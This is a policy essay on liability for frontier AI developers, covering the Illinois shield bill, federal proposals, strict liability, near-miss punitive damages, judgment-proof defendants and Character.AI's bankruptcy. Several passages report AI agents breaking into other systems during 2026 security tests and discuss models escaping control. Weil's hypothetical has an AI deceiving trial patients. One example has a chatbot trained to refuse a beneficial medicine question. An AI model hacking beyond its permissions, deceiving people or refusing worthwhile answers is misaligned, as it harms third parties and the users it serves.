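A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify for the liability shield by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose AI. It could instead sign an agreement giving a US federal agency access to its models for testing, and certify this to the state's attorney general. The models would not have to pass the tests. Compliance with another state's "substantially similar" framework would also count, so a company that already followed California's law on frontier AI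 might have gained the shield without doing anything new.

The whole act, including the shield, would cease to apply once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers, who would then depend on Congress for any protection.

### OpenAI's support and the bill's failure

OpenAI testified in favour of the bill. Its spokesperson said the approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer, of its global affairs team, argued against a patchwork of inconsistent state rules. Her argument has some merit because a developer releases one model to the whole country. However, it supports common safety requirements, which a state can adopt without removing anyone's right to sue.

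By May, OpenAI had changed its position. Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that the company did not support the shield, had been silent on it, and had backed the bill as a step towards national standards, according to a Transformer report quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with Cutinello's report that the bill was OpenAI's initiative, because the shield was the bill's central provision.

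Anthropic, which the bill would also have protected, opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, quotes two legal scholars who agreed. Anat Lior said that the law usually disregards a company's state of mind when its activities are highly dangerous, and that proving intent in a case about AI would be very hard. Weil objected that the bill would give developers near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement. A group called the Secure AI Project said that 90 per cent of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability. Few people would favour an exemption put that bluntly, so the poll is weak evidence of how they would view a shield with demanding conditions.

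Cunningham himself thought it "highly unlikely" that the final version would contain sweeping relief. After several deadline extensions, the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026 without a vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). A week later the legislature passed a different bill, SB 315, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) reports. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, which requires disclosure and outside audits but offers no shield. Only the attorney general can enforce it, so it gives victims no new right to sue, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

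### What Congress is considering

No prominent federal proposal would give developers a shield like the one in Illinois. Several federal proposals would stop states from making their own rules, as the White House urged in March 2026. The effect on victims depends on which state rules remain in force.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a June 2026 draft, would override state laws aimed specifically at AI model development for three years. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Obernolte lists general laws and judge-made (common-law) remedies as exceptions. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) adds that product liability claims would survive. A victim could therefore still sue for negligence. But a state statute that made AI developers strictly liable would be neither general nor common law, so the override might cancel it. The draft could therefore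 limit state legislatures' power to adapt liability to AI while leaving judges free to do so.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Trahan and Obernolte, has a narrower override. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would block new state duties on transparency about catastrophic risks, on auditing and on incident reporting, a list that does not include liability. Anthropic's draft bill would override state laws on much the same subjects, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

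The liability shield in the FRONTIER Act would protect auditors rather than developers. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed organisation to assess their safeguards. If a model the auditor had assessed then caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the auditor only for death or serious physical injury, not for property loss alone, according to the bill text published by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. They would also need clear and convincing evidence that the auditor's wilful misconduct caused the harm.

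Without protection from lawsuits, few firms might take the work, because an auditor's fees would be tiny compared with the cost of a catastrophe. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor that cannot be sued has less to lose by being lenient. The bill relies instead on government licensing and an annual report on whether auditors are independent of the industry.

Senate negotiators have discussed combining an override of state AI laws with a duty of care for developers and a federal power to block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that no bill text was public. A federal duty of care could give victims a firmer basis for their claims, or it could replace state claims with a duty that only the government can enforce.

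Other bills would increase developers' liability. Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they knew or had reason to know that an AI agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*).

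The November elections have probably made a broad override of state laws less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is now reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and may proceed without Obernolte. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

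### What a shield would have to buy

A liability shield can give a careful developer certainty about which safeguards are enough. That certainty is valuable, so a legislature could ask for a lot in return.

Suppose a model has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. A safeguard costing $4 million a year would cut the risk by 70 per cent. Because juries judge with hindsight and some victims never sue, the developer expects to pay for half of any harm, whether or not it has the safeguard.

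| Arrangement | Developer's yearly cost | Expected harm | Part that victims absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, no safeguard | $5 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| No shield, safeguard | $5.5 million | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| Shield that requires the safeguard | $4 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Shield that requires only published documents | Almost nothing | $10 million | $10 million |

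Without a shield, the developer saves $500,000 by leaving the safeguard out. If building the safeguard earned a shield, the developer would build it, and even the victims would be better off on average, though those still harmed would receive nothing from the developer. A shield granted for documents alone, which is close to what SB 3444 offers, would double the loss that victims absorb.

This result depends on the developer expecting to pay for only half of the harm. If it expected to pay for all of it, it would build the safeguard anyway, because doing so would cut its total cost from $10 million to $7 million. The shield would then add no safety and would only take compensation away from victims. A legislature should therefore offer a shield only for safeguards that developers do not already have, and not for obeying California's law.

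Someone other than the developer would also have to check that the safeguards work, and the liability shield would have to lapse if they stopped working. Htin argues that developers should have a continuing duty to update their models, and that failing to fix a known vulnerability after release should count as negligence. Applying that rule to a shield would fix the main defect in the Illinois bill, which tested compliance only up to the day of release.

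Htin also favours a weaker kind of protection, in which following a recognised standard is evidence of reasonable care that a victim can try to rebut. Texas already protects developers that follow the risk management framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology or a similar framework. Rebuttable protection gives developers less certainty, but a victim can still win by showing that the standard was out of date or that the company followed it only on paper. A legislature that wanted to give developers full certainty would need another source of compensation for victims, such as compulsory insurance or an industry fund.

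## Liability without fault and extra damages for near misses

Strict liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful, whereas a liability shield can excuse a developer that was careless. Courts have moved product liability back towards asking what was reasonable, but an older kind of strict liability still covers activities that stay dangerous however carefully people carry them out. Several proposals would extend this older kind to AI.

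### From a flooded mine to the modern tests

In the 1860s John Rylands, an English mill owner, had contractors build a reservoir above disused mine shafts. Rylands did not know about the shafts, and the contractors did not seal them properly. Water broke through and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine nearby. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords made Rylands pay even though he had not been careless himself. The judges held that someone who brought a dangerous thing onto land for a "non-natural" use was liable if it escaped.

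American courts developed a broader rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of someone hit by rubble from a dynamite blast, who can claim compensation even if the blasting crew took reasonable precautions. To decide what else qualifies, courts often turn to the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. The second edition (1977) lists six factors for judges to weigh: the likelihood of harm, its severity, whether reasonable care could remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and whether its value to the community outweighs the danger. The third edition (2010) requires only that the activity create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common usage.

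Once an activity qualifies as abnormally dangerous, the victim has to prove that it caused the harm and that the harm came from the danger that made the activity qualify. The victim does not have to name a precaution the defendant should have taken.

Strict liability does not necessarily lead to more precautions. In the flight-data example, the developer builds the ceiling on requests but does not hire the engineer, whether the rule is negligence or strict liability. The $10,000 of expected harm that remains each year falls on the data firm under negligence and on the developer under strict liability.

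The choice between negligence and strict liability affects how much of a risky activity takes place. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $8,000 a year by offering its agent to one more industry, but this would add $10,000 of expected harm even after every sensible precaution. The developer would go ahead under negligence, because a careful developer owes nothing, but not under strict liability, because it would have to pay for the harm. Weil compares this with driving. After an accident, a court asks whether the driver of an SUV was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Strict liability gives the driver a reason to consider that risk before setting off.

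For AI, the equivalent question is whether to release a model yet. A strictly liable developer would wait whenever waiting cost it less than the expected harm. It would also have a reason to try to invent new safeguards, which negligence law only weakly encourages.

### Whether a frontier model qualifies

Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, according to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A judge would have to extend the rule on dangerous activities to cover them. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil said that the judge, not the jury, would decide whether to do so, and might decide differently for each company in the chain.

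The argument for liability without fault is that nobody knows how to make these systems reliably safe, so a developer can follow every best practice and still cause a disaster. If that is true, reasonable care cannot remove the risk. The harm could also be very large, which also favours liability without fault under the 1977 factors.

Strict liability is harder to apply to deliberate misuse. The third edition's test concerns the danger that remains when everyone takes reasonable care, and a terrorist who uses a model to make a weapon is not taking reasonable care. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous items strictly liable for what buyers do. In gun cases, courts have reasoned that the danger comes from improper use rather than from the sale.

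The doctrine fits better when a model does harm while its own developer is running it, as in the 2026 security tests. But negligence is the more natural claim if ordinary care would have prevented the harm, and OpenAI's existing monitor might have prevented the harm at Hugging Face. Copied code and data also may not count as physical harm. The doctrine would fit better still if a model caused physical damage that no known safeguard could have prevented, but no such case has reached a court.

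Common usage is a further obstacle. Although only a handful of companies train frontier models, the activity could still count as common. The commentary in the third edition treats gas mains and electric wires as common even though few companies run them, partly because they reach most people's homes. A developer would argue that chatbots do too. Ramakrishnan adds that more developers, including foreign ones, will probably soon have models with dangerous capabilities, which will make it harder to call developing them uncommon. A judge applying the 1977 factors could give common usage little weight, but under the third edition it would defeat the claim.

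Because of these obstacles, courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers without help from a legislature, which can simply declare an activity abnormally dangerous.

### The Senate hearing of 30 September 2026

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired a subcommittee hearing on AI agents that break into other people's systems. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes his summary of the principle, "if you break it, you pay for it", which taken literally means strict liability.

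Hawley's plan, which was milder than the slogan, would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the next day, sets a lower bar for suing developers, but a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing even if they failed. Anyone who knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage would be liable, MeriTalk reports.

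The criminal part may change the law more. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. Hawley proposed letting prosecutors charge a company that knew its agents could commit crimes and did not create reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Murphy said that the heads of big AI companies would face prison if they did not develop AI responsibly.

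Ohm asked Congress to consider strict liability when an agent causes injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Senator Blackburn's draft bill from March already includes strict liability claims against developers, according to Barnes & Thornburg.

*Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026) accurately described the push for civil and criminal liability as bipartisan, but Hawley had little support from other Republicans on the panel. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China, and Ernst said that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China, which tightly restricts the internet, would let rogue agents operate unchecked. The White House preferred a voluntary commitment that AI executives had signed the day before. President Trump called it "morally binding", but a moral obligation gives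 victims no legal basis to sue.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is the fullest attempt to write strict liability for AI into law. Published in July 2026, it is a text that any state legislature could adopt. It declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is an abnormally dangerous activity, so courts would not have to decide whether the activity is in common usage.

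The bill covers companies that have carried out a training run of more than 10^26 computing operations and that develop, maintain or control a frontier model. The model must be able to work in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and be capable of causing a catastrophe. Developers are strictly liable only if a catastrophe happens, which the bill defines as any of the following:

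- 100 deaths
- 500 people with substantial injuries or illness
- more than $1 billion of property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

These thresholds are close to those in Illinois SB 3444, which would have removed liability for some of the same disasters. Hugging Face and the flight-data firm would gain nothing from the bill unless a court classified their systems as critical infrastructure.

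Deaths and injuries count if they come from one event or build up over 12 months across all of a developer's models. The family of the first person to die in a year therefore could not know whether strict liability applied until 99 more people had died. Infrastructure disruption has no numerical threshold, so courts would have to decide whether a two-hour failure at a water company is "significant".

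Developers would have few defences. They could not argue that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or against its design, or that they had followed industry practice. They could still argue that the model did not cause the harm, that their own part in it was too remote, or that the damage fell below a threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) justifies this strictness partly on the grounds that proof is difficult when only the developers have the evidence about design and safety choices.

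If several developers contributed to a model, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them, and that developer could then claim shares from the others. The bill exempts deployers, cloud providers, users and universities, though they remain subject to negligence law. In Calabresi's terms, this assumes that the developer is the cheapest cost avoider in every catastrophe. That assumption is reasonable when a model escapes control, but not when a deployer connects a chatbot to a power station without checking it.

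Victims could sue alone or as a class for up to six years after discovering the injury, and a developer could not use a contract to force them into arbitration or to make its customers cover the damages. The state's attorney general could seek up to $5 million per violation, with no cap where critical infrastructure is involved. However, the strict liability section makes developers pay for harm without forbidding anything, so it is unclear what would count as a violation. Several clauses also refer to a "high-capability" model, a term the bill never properly defines.

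### Misuse, open models and lost benefits

Ramakrishnan's main objection to general strict liability concerns misuse. If a model taught programming so well that a novice learned to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and stole the contents, the developer would have to compensate the owner simply for building a model that teaches well. Ramakrishnan thinks virtually no court would accept that.

Supporters could limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, but someone would have to decide which capabilities qualify. Running a cyberattack unaided is more dangerous than finding flaws in complex code, which is more dangerous than finding flaws in simple code. Ramakrishnan argues that ranking these dangers requires the same judgements as a negligence case. The institute's bill avoids this problem by basing liability on the size of the harm instead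 of the capability, so it could apply to the programming teacher if a pupil shut down a power grid.

Weil's partial answer is that a gun that works for home defence also works for murder, whereas an AI developer can build safeguards that allow good uses and block bad ones. It therefore makes some sense to hold developers liable when those safeguards fail. Sometimes, though, the target can prevent the harm more easily. Liu reports testimony that an AI-guided attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, tried thousands of password combinations and failed because the utility had changed its default credentials.

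Critics also worry that liability will crush small developers and open research. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argued that state liability rules in general would crush small developers. Weil replied that strict liability involves no compliance procedures that could differ from state to state. The computing threshold in the institute's bill also spares small companies, although a more efficient developer could build a dangerous model below it.

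Open models are a harder case because a developer cannot monitor or recall copies of a model once it publishes the weights. It would still be strictly liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe, including one caused by a modified copy. Many developers would stop publishing weights, and outside researchers would lose a tool for studying how models work, a benefit that strict liability does not account for. Developers could instead give only vetted researchers access to the weights, which would preserve much of the safety research but not the competition that open models bring.

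The most general objection is that liability can discourage worthwhile activities (over-deterrence), as it did for the fully liable developer in the early-release example. Suppose, as another example, that a chatbot tells users the safe dose of a common medicine. Each answer is worth $50 to the user and earns the developer a few cents, but one answer in a million leads to a death. At $10 million a life, roughly the value US regulators use, the expected harm is $10 per answer. Society gains about $40 from each answer, but a strictly liable developer would train the model to refuse. Under negligence, the developer would owe nothing if answering was reasonable.

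Weil replies that if the benefits exceed the risks, customers will pay higher prices and development will continue at roughly the same pace. By that reasoning, the user in this example would pay $10 for an answer worth $50. But people seldom know what an answer is worth before they read it, and many benefits go to people who are not customers. For example, when a model helps a programmer fix a widely used program, everyone who runs that program is safer.

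For such benefits, Weil and the economist Steven Shavell recommend subsidies alongside strict liability. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change whether the model answers the medicine question, because the developer would receive the money either way. Only a subsidy for particular answers would help, and no government could run one. Ramakrishnan also points to vaccines. Liability probably drove some vaccines from the market, and research flourished after Congress shielded manufacturers from it.

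This objection is stronger against strict liability for everyday harm than against a rule for catastrophes, where the developer's gain from one more release is small compared with the possible loss. But the institute's bill blurs that distinction by adding up deaths over a year. At the rate in the example, a chatbot that gave 100 million answers about medicine in a year would cause about 100 deaths and come under strict liability, even though it did far more good than harm. Counting only deaths from a single event would fix this, but would exclude disasters that unfold slowly.

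Ramakrishnan would rather keep negligence and make it easier to prove. If a model clearly malfunctioned, or did something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, a jury could infer from that alone that the developer was careless. A stronger version would require the developer to prove it had been careful. Victims would no longer have to identify the missing safeguard, and developers would not pay for reasonable answers that turned out badly. But developers would still not pay for accidents that no reasonable care could have prevented, which are the ones Weil worries about most.

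### Damages for a catastrophe that did not happen

Strict liability has little effect on the largest risks, because nobody can sue after human extinction, and a company that killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had compensated their families. Weil proposes that when a smaller accident shows that a developer ran a risk of catastrophe, the developer should pay for that risk as well as for the accident. The extra payment would be punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation.

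The formula, as Weil sets it out in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is

*S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)*

*S* is the punitive award to one plaintiff. *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, judged at the time of training or release. *C_P* is the plaintiff's own loss and *C_T* is the total loss that courts can compensate. *E_P* measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected with the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve this kind of injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by 10 per cent. *E_A* is its average across all the injuries.

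Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives some, and they suffer side effects. To use invented figures, suppose the deceived patients lose $20 million in total, and other patients lose $30 million because the system miscalculated doses. Suppose the court also finds that releasing the system carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million a life, that catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, so *N* is one ten-thousandth of that, or $1 billion.

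| Patients | Loss | Link to catastrophe (*E_P*) | Calculation | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived by the system | $20 million | 1 | $1 billion × 20/50 × 1/0.52 | $769 million |
| Given wrong doses | $30 million | 0.2 | $1 billion × 30/50 × 0.2/0.52 | $231 million |
| All | $50 million | 0.52 (average, weighted by loss) | | $1 billion |

The deceived patients receive more because a system that deceives people to reach its goal is closer to one that might cause a catastrophe. A developer that fixed only the arithmetic would save the $30 million in compensation, but the whole $1 billion in punitive damages would then go to the deceived patients. To reduce that amount, the developer would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe or prevent every injury that could lead to a lawsuit.

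The result depends heavily on how the court measures *C_T*. Suppose that, at release, there was a 10 per cent chance that the system would injure anyone in these ways. If the court uses the actual loss of $50 million, the developer pays $1 billion one time in ten, an average of $100 million for a risk valued at $1 billion. If the court uses the loss expected at release, which was $5 million, the punitive damages rise to $10 billion and the average payment matches the risk. Weil defines *C_T* as expected harm but then suggests measuring it by the harm actually done, which would deter too little.

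Existing law is an obstacle to extra damages for near misses. Weil notes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and that there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. A legislature could change both rules, but not the limits that the US Constitution places on the ratio of punitive damages to compensation. In 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that few awards well above nine to one would be constitutional. In the example, the ratio is 20 to one using the lower figure and 200 to one using the higher.

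Critics also doubt that a jury could estimate *N*. Weil suggests using one set of tests to estimate the chance that the model is capable of causing a particular catastrophe, and another to estimate the chance that it would cause one if it were capable. If each chance were 1 per cent, multiplying them would give the 1 in 10,000 used above. Weil told Filan that jurors already put figures on pain and suffering, and that they need only be right on average for developers to expect to pay the correct amount.

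It would be hard for a jury to be right on average here. Suppose one expert thinks there was also a one in a million chance of human extinction. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, that adds $80 billion to *N*. Another expert who puts the chance at one in a billion would add $80 million. A jury could not tell from the evidence of a drug trial which of them to believe. Its errors would not cancel out, because a company that goes bankrupt at $50 billion pays no more when the jury overestimates, but pays less when it underestimates.

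Lawsuits already give developers a reason not to look for dangers, and near-miss damages would strengthen it. Anthropic found its three break-ins only by searching old test records, and a company that expected such a search to cost it $10 billion might not begin. Weil has conceded that developers might also try to eliminate small accidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk behind them. The formula therefore gives more weight to injuries closely linked to that risk, but it cannot charge a developer for an incident that nobody discovered. It would need compulsory reporting, with penalties for concealment comparable in size to the damages.

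Even with honest reporting, the method works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. In the clinical-trial example, there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, and each near miss requires punitive damages of $10 billion, which Weil estimates is about as much as the largest insurance policies cover. With only ten near misses for every catastrophe, the same risk would require $1 trillion per near miss.

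## When damages exceed what a company can pay

A court can order a developer with $50 billion in assets to pay $1 trillion, but the developer can lose only $50 billion. The larger award gives it no more reason to be careful than a $50 billion award would, and gets the victims no more money. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it owes. Even a very rich company can be judgment-proof if the harm is large enough.

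*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains how limited assets change behaviour. A person with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability like one that creates $30,000, since either would take everything. Shavell also imagines an electricity company with $100 million that could build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage. The company may build the plant even if society would be better off without it, and then spend too little on running it safely. It also has less reason to buy insurance. If an AI developer with $20 billion bought cover for $100 billion of harm, four-fifths of its premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

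### How wealth affects care

Suppose a new model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a $300 million precaution would cut that chance to 0.5 per cent. The precaution would reduce expected harm by $500 million, so society should want the developer to take it.

Under strict liability, a developer with $20 billion expects to lose $200 million without the precaution and $100 million with it. It does not take the precaution, because it would spend $300 million to save $100 million. The saving is 0.5 per cent of what the developer owns, so it exceeds the $300 million cost only if the developer has more than $60 billion.

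Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so the precaution removes all of its liability. This saves the developer 1 per cent of its assets, which is more than $300 million if its assets exceed $30 billion.

| Developer's assets | Expected cost without the precaution, under either rule | Cost with it, strict liability | Cost with it, negligence | Who takes the precaution |
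|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $200 million | $400 million | $300 million | Nobody |
| $40 billion | $400 million | $500 million | $300 million | Only a developer facing negligence |
| $80 billion | $800 million | $700 million | $300 million | A developer facing either rule |

Supporters of strict liability want it most for catastrophes, but those are the harms most likely to exceed a developer's assets. A developer with assets between $30 billion and $60 billion would not take a worthwhile precaution under strict liability that it would take under a negligence rule.

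But negligence has this advantage only for precautions a court would expect a careful developer to take. Strict liability gives even the developer with $20 billion some reason to look for new precautions, since each tenth of a percentage point cut from the chance of disaster lowers its expected payout by $20 million.

Negligence can also do worse than strict liability when the decision is whether to release the model at all. Suppose a developer with $40 billion expects the model to earn $350 million before paying for the precaution. Under negligence, it spends $300 million on the precaution, releases the model and keeps $50 million, although $500 million of expected harm remains. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $400 million in damages, more than the model would earn, so it does not release it. Unless users would gain a great deal from the model, society is better off without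 it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan reach a similarly mixed result in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, which analyzes several kinds of precaution. They find that negligence may leave society better off, worse off or no different.

Shavell's ranking of the two rules also assumes that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* argues that if care costs money, strict liability produces more of it than negligence does. If the company goes bankrupt, victims can't collect the money it has already spent on care, so under strict liability the company in effect gets its precautions at a discount. In the illustration, the developer has a 0.5 per cent chance of losing the $300 million anyway, so the discount is only $1.5 million, which lowers the strict liability threshold from $60 billion to $59.7 billion. The objection matters more when an accident is quite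 likely.

All these thresholds refer to money that a court can reach, which may be much less than a company's stock market value. That value depends on expected future profits, which a catastrophe could wipe out. Companies can also reduce the assets that a court can reach. After Congress in effect removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills in 1990, shippers and owners of oil cargoes began reorganizing their businesses to reduce their exposure. A developer could similarly put a risky model into a subsidiary with little money of its own.

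### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Victims can be left unsure of being paid even when the harm falls short of a catastrophe. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed "in principle" to settle several families' lawsuits over harm to their children (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). One was Megan Garcia's, in which a judge had treated the app as a product. The families, from states including Colorado, Florida, Texas and New York, accused the companies of releasing chatbots without enough safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens*, 2026). The lawyers still had to write the settlements and get them signed. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise their deal or reopen it (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to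 teen suicide*, 2026).

Nine months later the five family settlements were neither final nor paid, according to F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, a German report that cites Reuters. The amounts are secret. Character.AI's owner filed on 12 October for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, in which an American company reorganises or sells its business under a court's supervision. It estimated both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. By early December there was still no public sign of a payment to the families.

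At Character.AI's auction at the start of December, Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by a venture fund, won the app and the business with a $24.7 million cash bid, and Disney won a non-exclusive licence to the technology for $20 million, as CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports. The cash bids total $44.7 million, less than the low end of the company's own estimate of its liabilities. The sales are not final. A judge was due to consider them on 7 December, but state attorneys general who oppose them asked on 3 December for a week's delay (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*).

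In an American bankruptcy, secured lenders and the professionals who handle the case are generally paid first, and people with injury claims usually share what is left with the other ordinary creditors. If $30 million remained for ordinary creditors whose claims totaled $75 million, a family with a $1 million settlement would receive $400,000.

Lawsuits alone do not explain Character.AI's bankruptcy. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, largely on computing power and specialist staff. At that rate, it would have used up assets of $50 million to $100 million in roughly six to twelve months even if nobody had sued. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The lawsuits may have made it harder to raise more money, but how much harder is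 unknown. The courts never decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths and injuries.

The case is better evidence of how quickly the money available to victims can shrink. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets*. Google licensed its technology and rehired its founders the following year. Before the bankruptcy, Disney hired 66 of the 86 remaining employees and expects to pay them $180 million over three years, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. That is nine times the price of Disney's licence, and none of it goes to creditors. Representatives of 41 states complained that the hiring had disadvantaged other bidders. Because an AI company's staff may be worth more than anything it owns, victims may recover less if the staff leave before damages are paid.

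### Making someone richer answer

Victims can sometimes collect from a wealthier company connected with the one that harmed them. Shavell recommends this where the wealthier company could have controlled the risk. The families sued both Character.AI and Google, partly because of Google's ties to the founders, and the bankruptcy does not automatically end claims against Google. The families may still be paid in full if Google must cover the settlements, but the terms are not public. Google says it had no role in designing or managing Character.AI's model. If so, making Google pay would compensate the families but do little to make such models safer. Disney and the former employees also negotiated releases from legal claims, which the judge has so far declined to approve.

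A government could instead let only companies with a minimum level of assets develop frontier models. In the illustration, strict liability would work if that minimum were just over $60 billion. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules may keep out companies that should be allowed in. Shavell's earlier paper describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but whose expected harm is only $100,000. Some owners could easily pay $100,000 but do not have $2 million. A $60 billion minimum would leave frontier AI to a few of the world's richest companies, which would trouble anyone worried about concentrated power.

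Safety regulation works even on a company with no money to lose, if the regulator knows what to require. The company still pays nothing for harm that occurs despite the rules, so it may take on too many risky projects. The threat of prison, which Senator Murphy raised for the heads of AI companies, affects executives who would otherwise lose only their jobs and shares. Shavell notes that criminal penalties are expensive for society to impose, and prosecutors would have to prove what an executive knew.

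### How nuclear operators share the cost

Another way to raise more money is to make a whole industry pay for a disaster that one company causes. Congress has done this for nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act, which it passed in 1957, when insurers would not fully cover a serious reactor accident and companies were reluctant to build reactors without insurance.

The operator of a large reactor in the United States must now carry $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator of a large reactor has to contribute afterwards, whoever was at fault. Each owes up to about $158 million per reactor, a figure the Nuclear Regulatory Commission last adjusted for inflation in 2023, plus up to 5 per cent for legal costs. There are around 95 such reactors, so the contributions could total about $15 billion, or roughly $16 billion with the insurance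 and the legal surcharge.

The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress extended in 2024 until 2065, limits nuclear operators' liability to about $16 billion per accident. Congress has promised to consider further compensation, but has not set any money aside. A $100 billion accident would therefore leave about $84 billion without a guaranteed source of payment. Operators also pay their contributions in instalments of no more than about $25 million per reactor each year, so a full contribution would take more than six years, while people who had lost their homes would need money at once.

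No US nuclear accident has yet been expensive enough to require contributions from other operators under the Price-Anderson Act. The operator's insurance covered the roughly $71 million in claims and legal costs from the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Act has therefore kept a large sum available for decades at little cost, but nobody knows how willingly operators would pay for a competitor's accident.

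### A similar scheme for frontier AI

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. He models this on the associations through which American insurers pay the customers of an insurer that fails. Each developer's share would depend on its risk, which a formula would estimate from the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

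In the earlier illustration, a developer causes $100 billion of harm but has only $20 billion, so the other developers would owe the remaining $80 billion. Suppose there are four of them.

| Other developer | Share | Owes after the catastrophe | Expected saving if the first developer takes the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $32 billion | $160 million |
| B | 30% | $24 billion | $120 million |
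| C | 20% | $16 billion | $80 million |
| D | 10% | $8 billion | $40 million |
| All four | 100% | $80 billion | $400 million |

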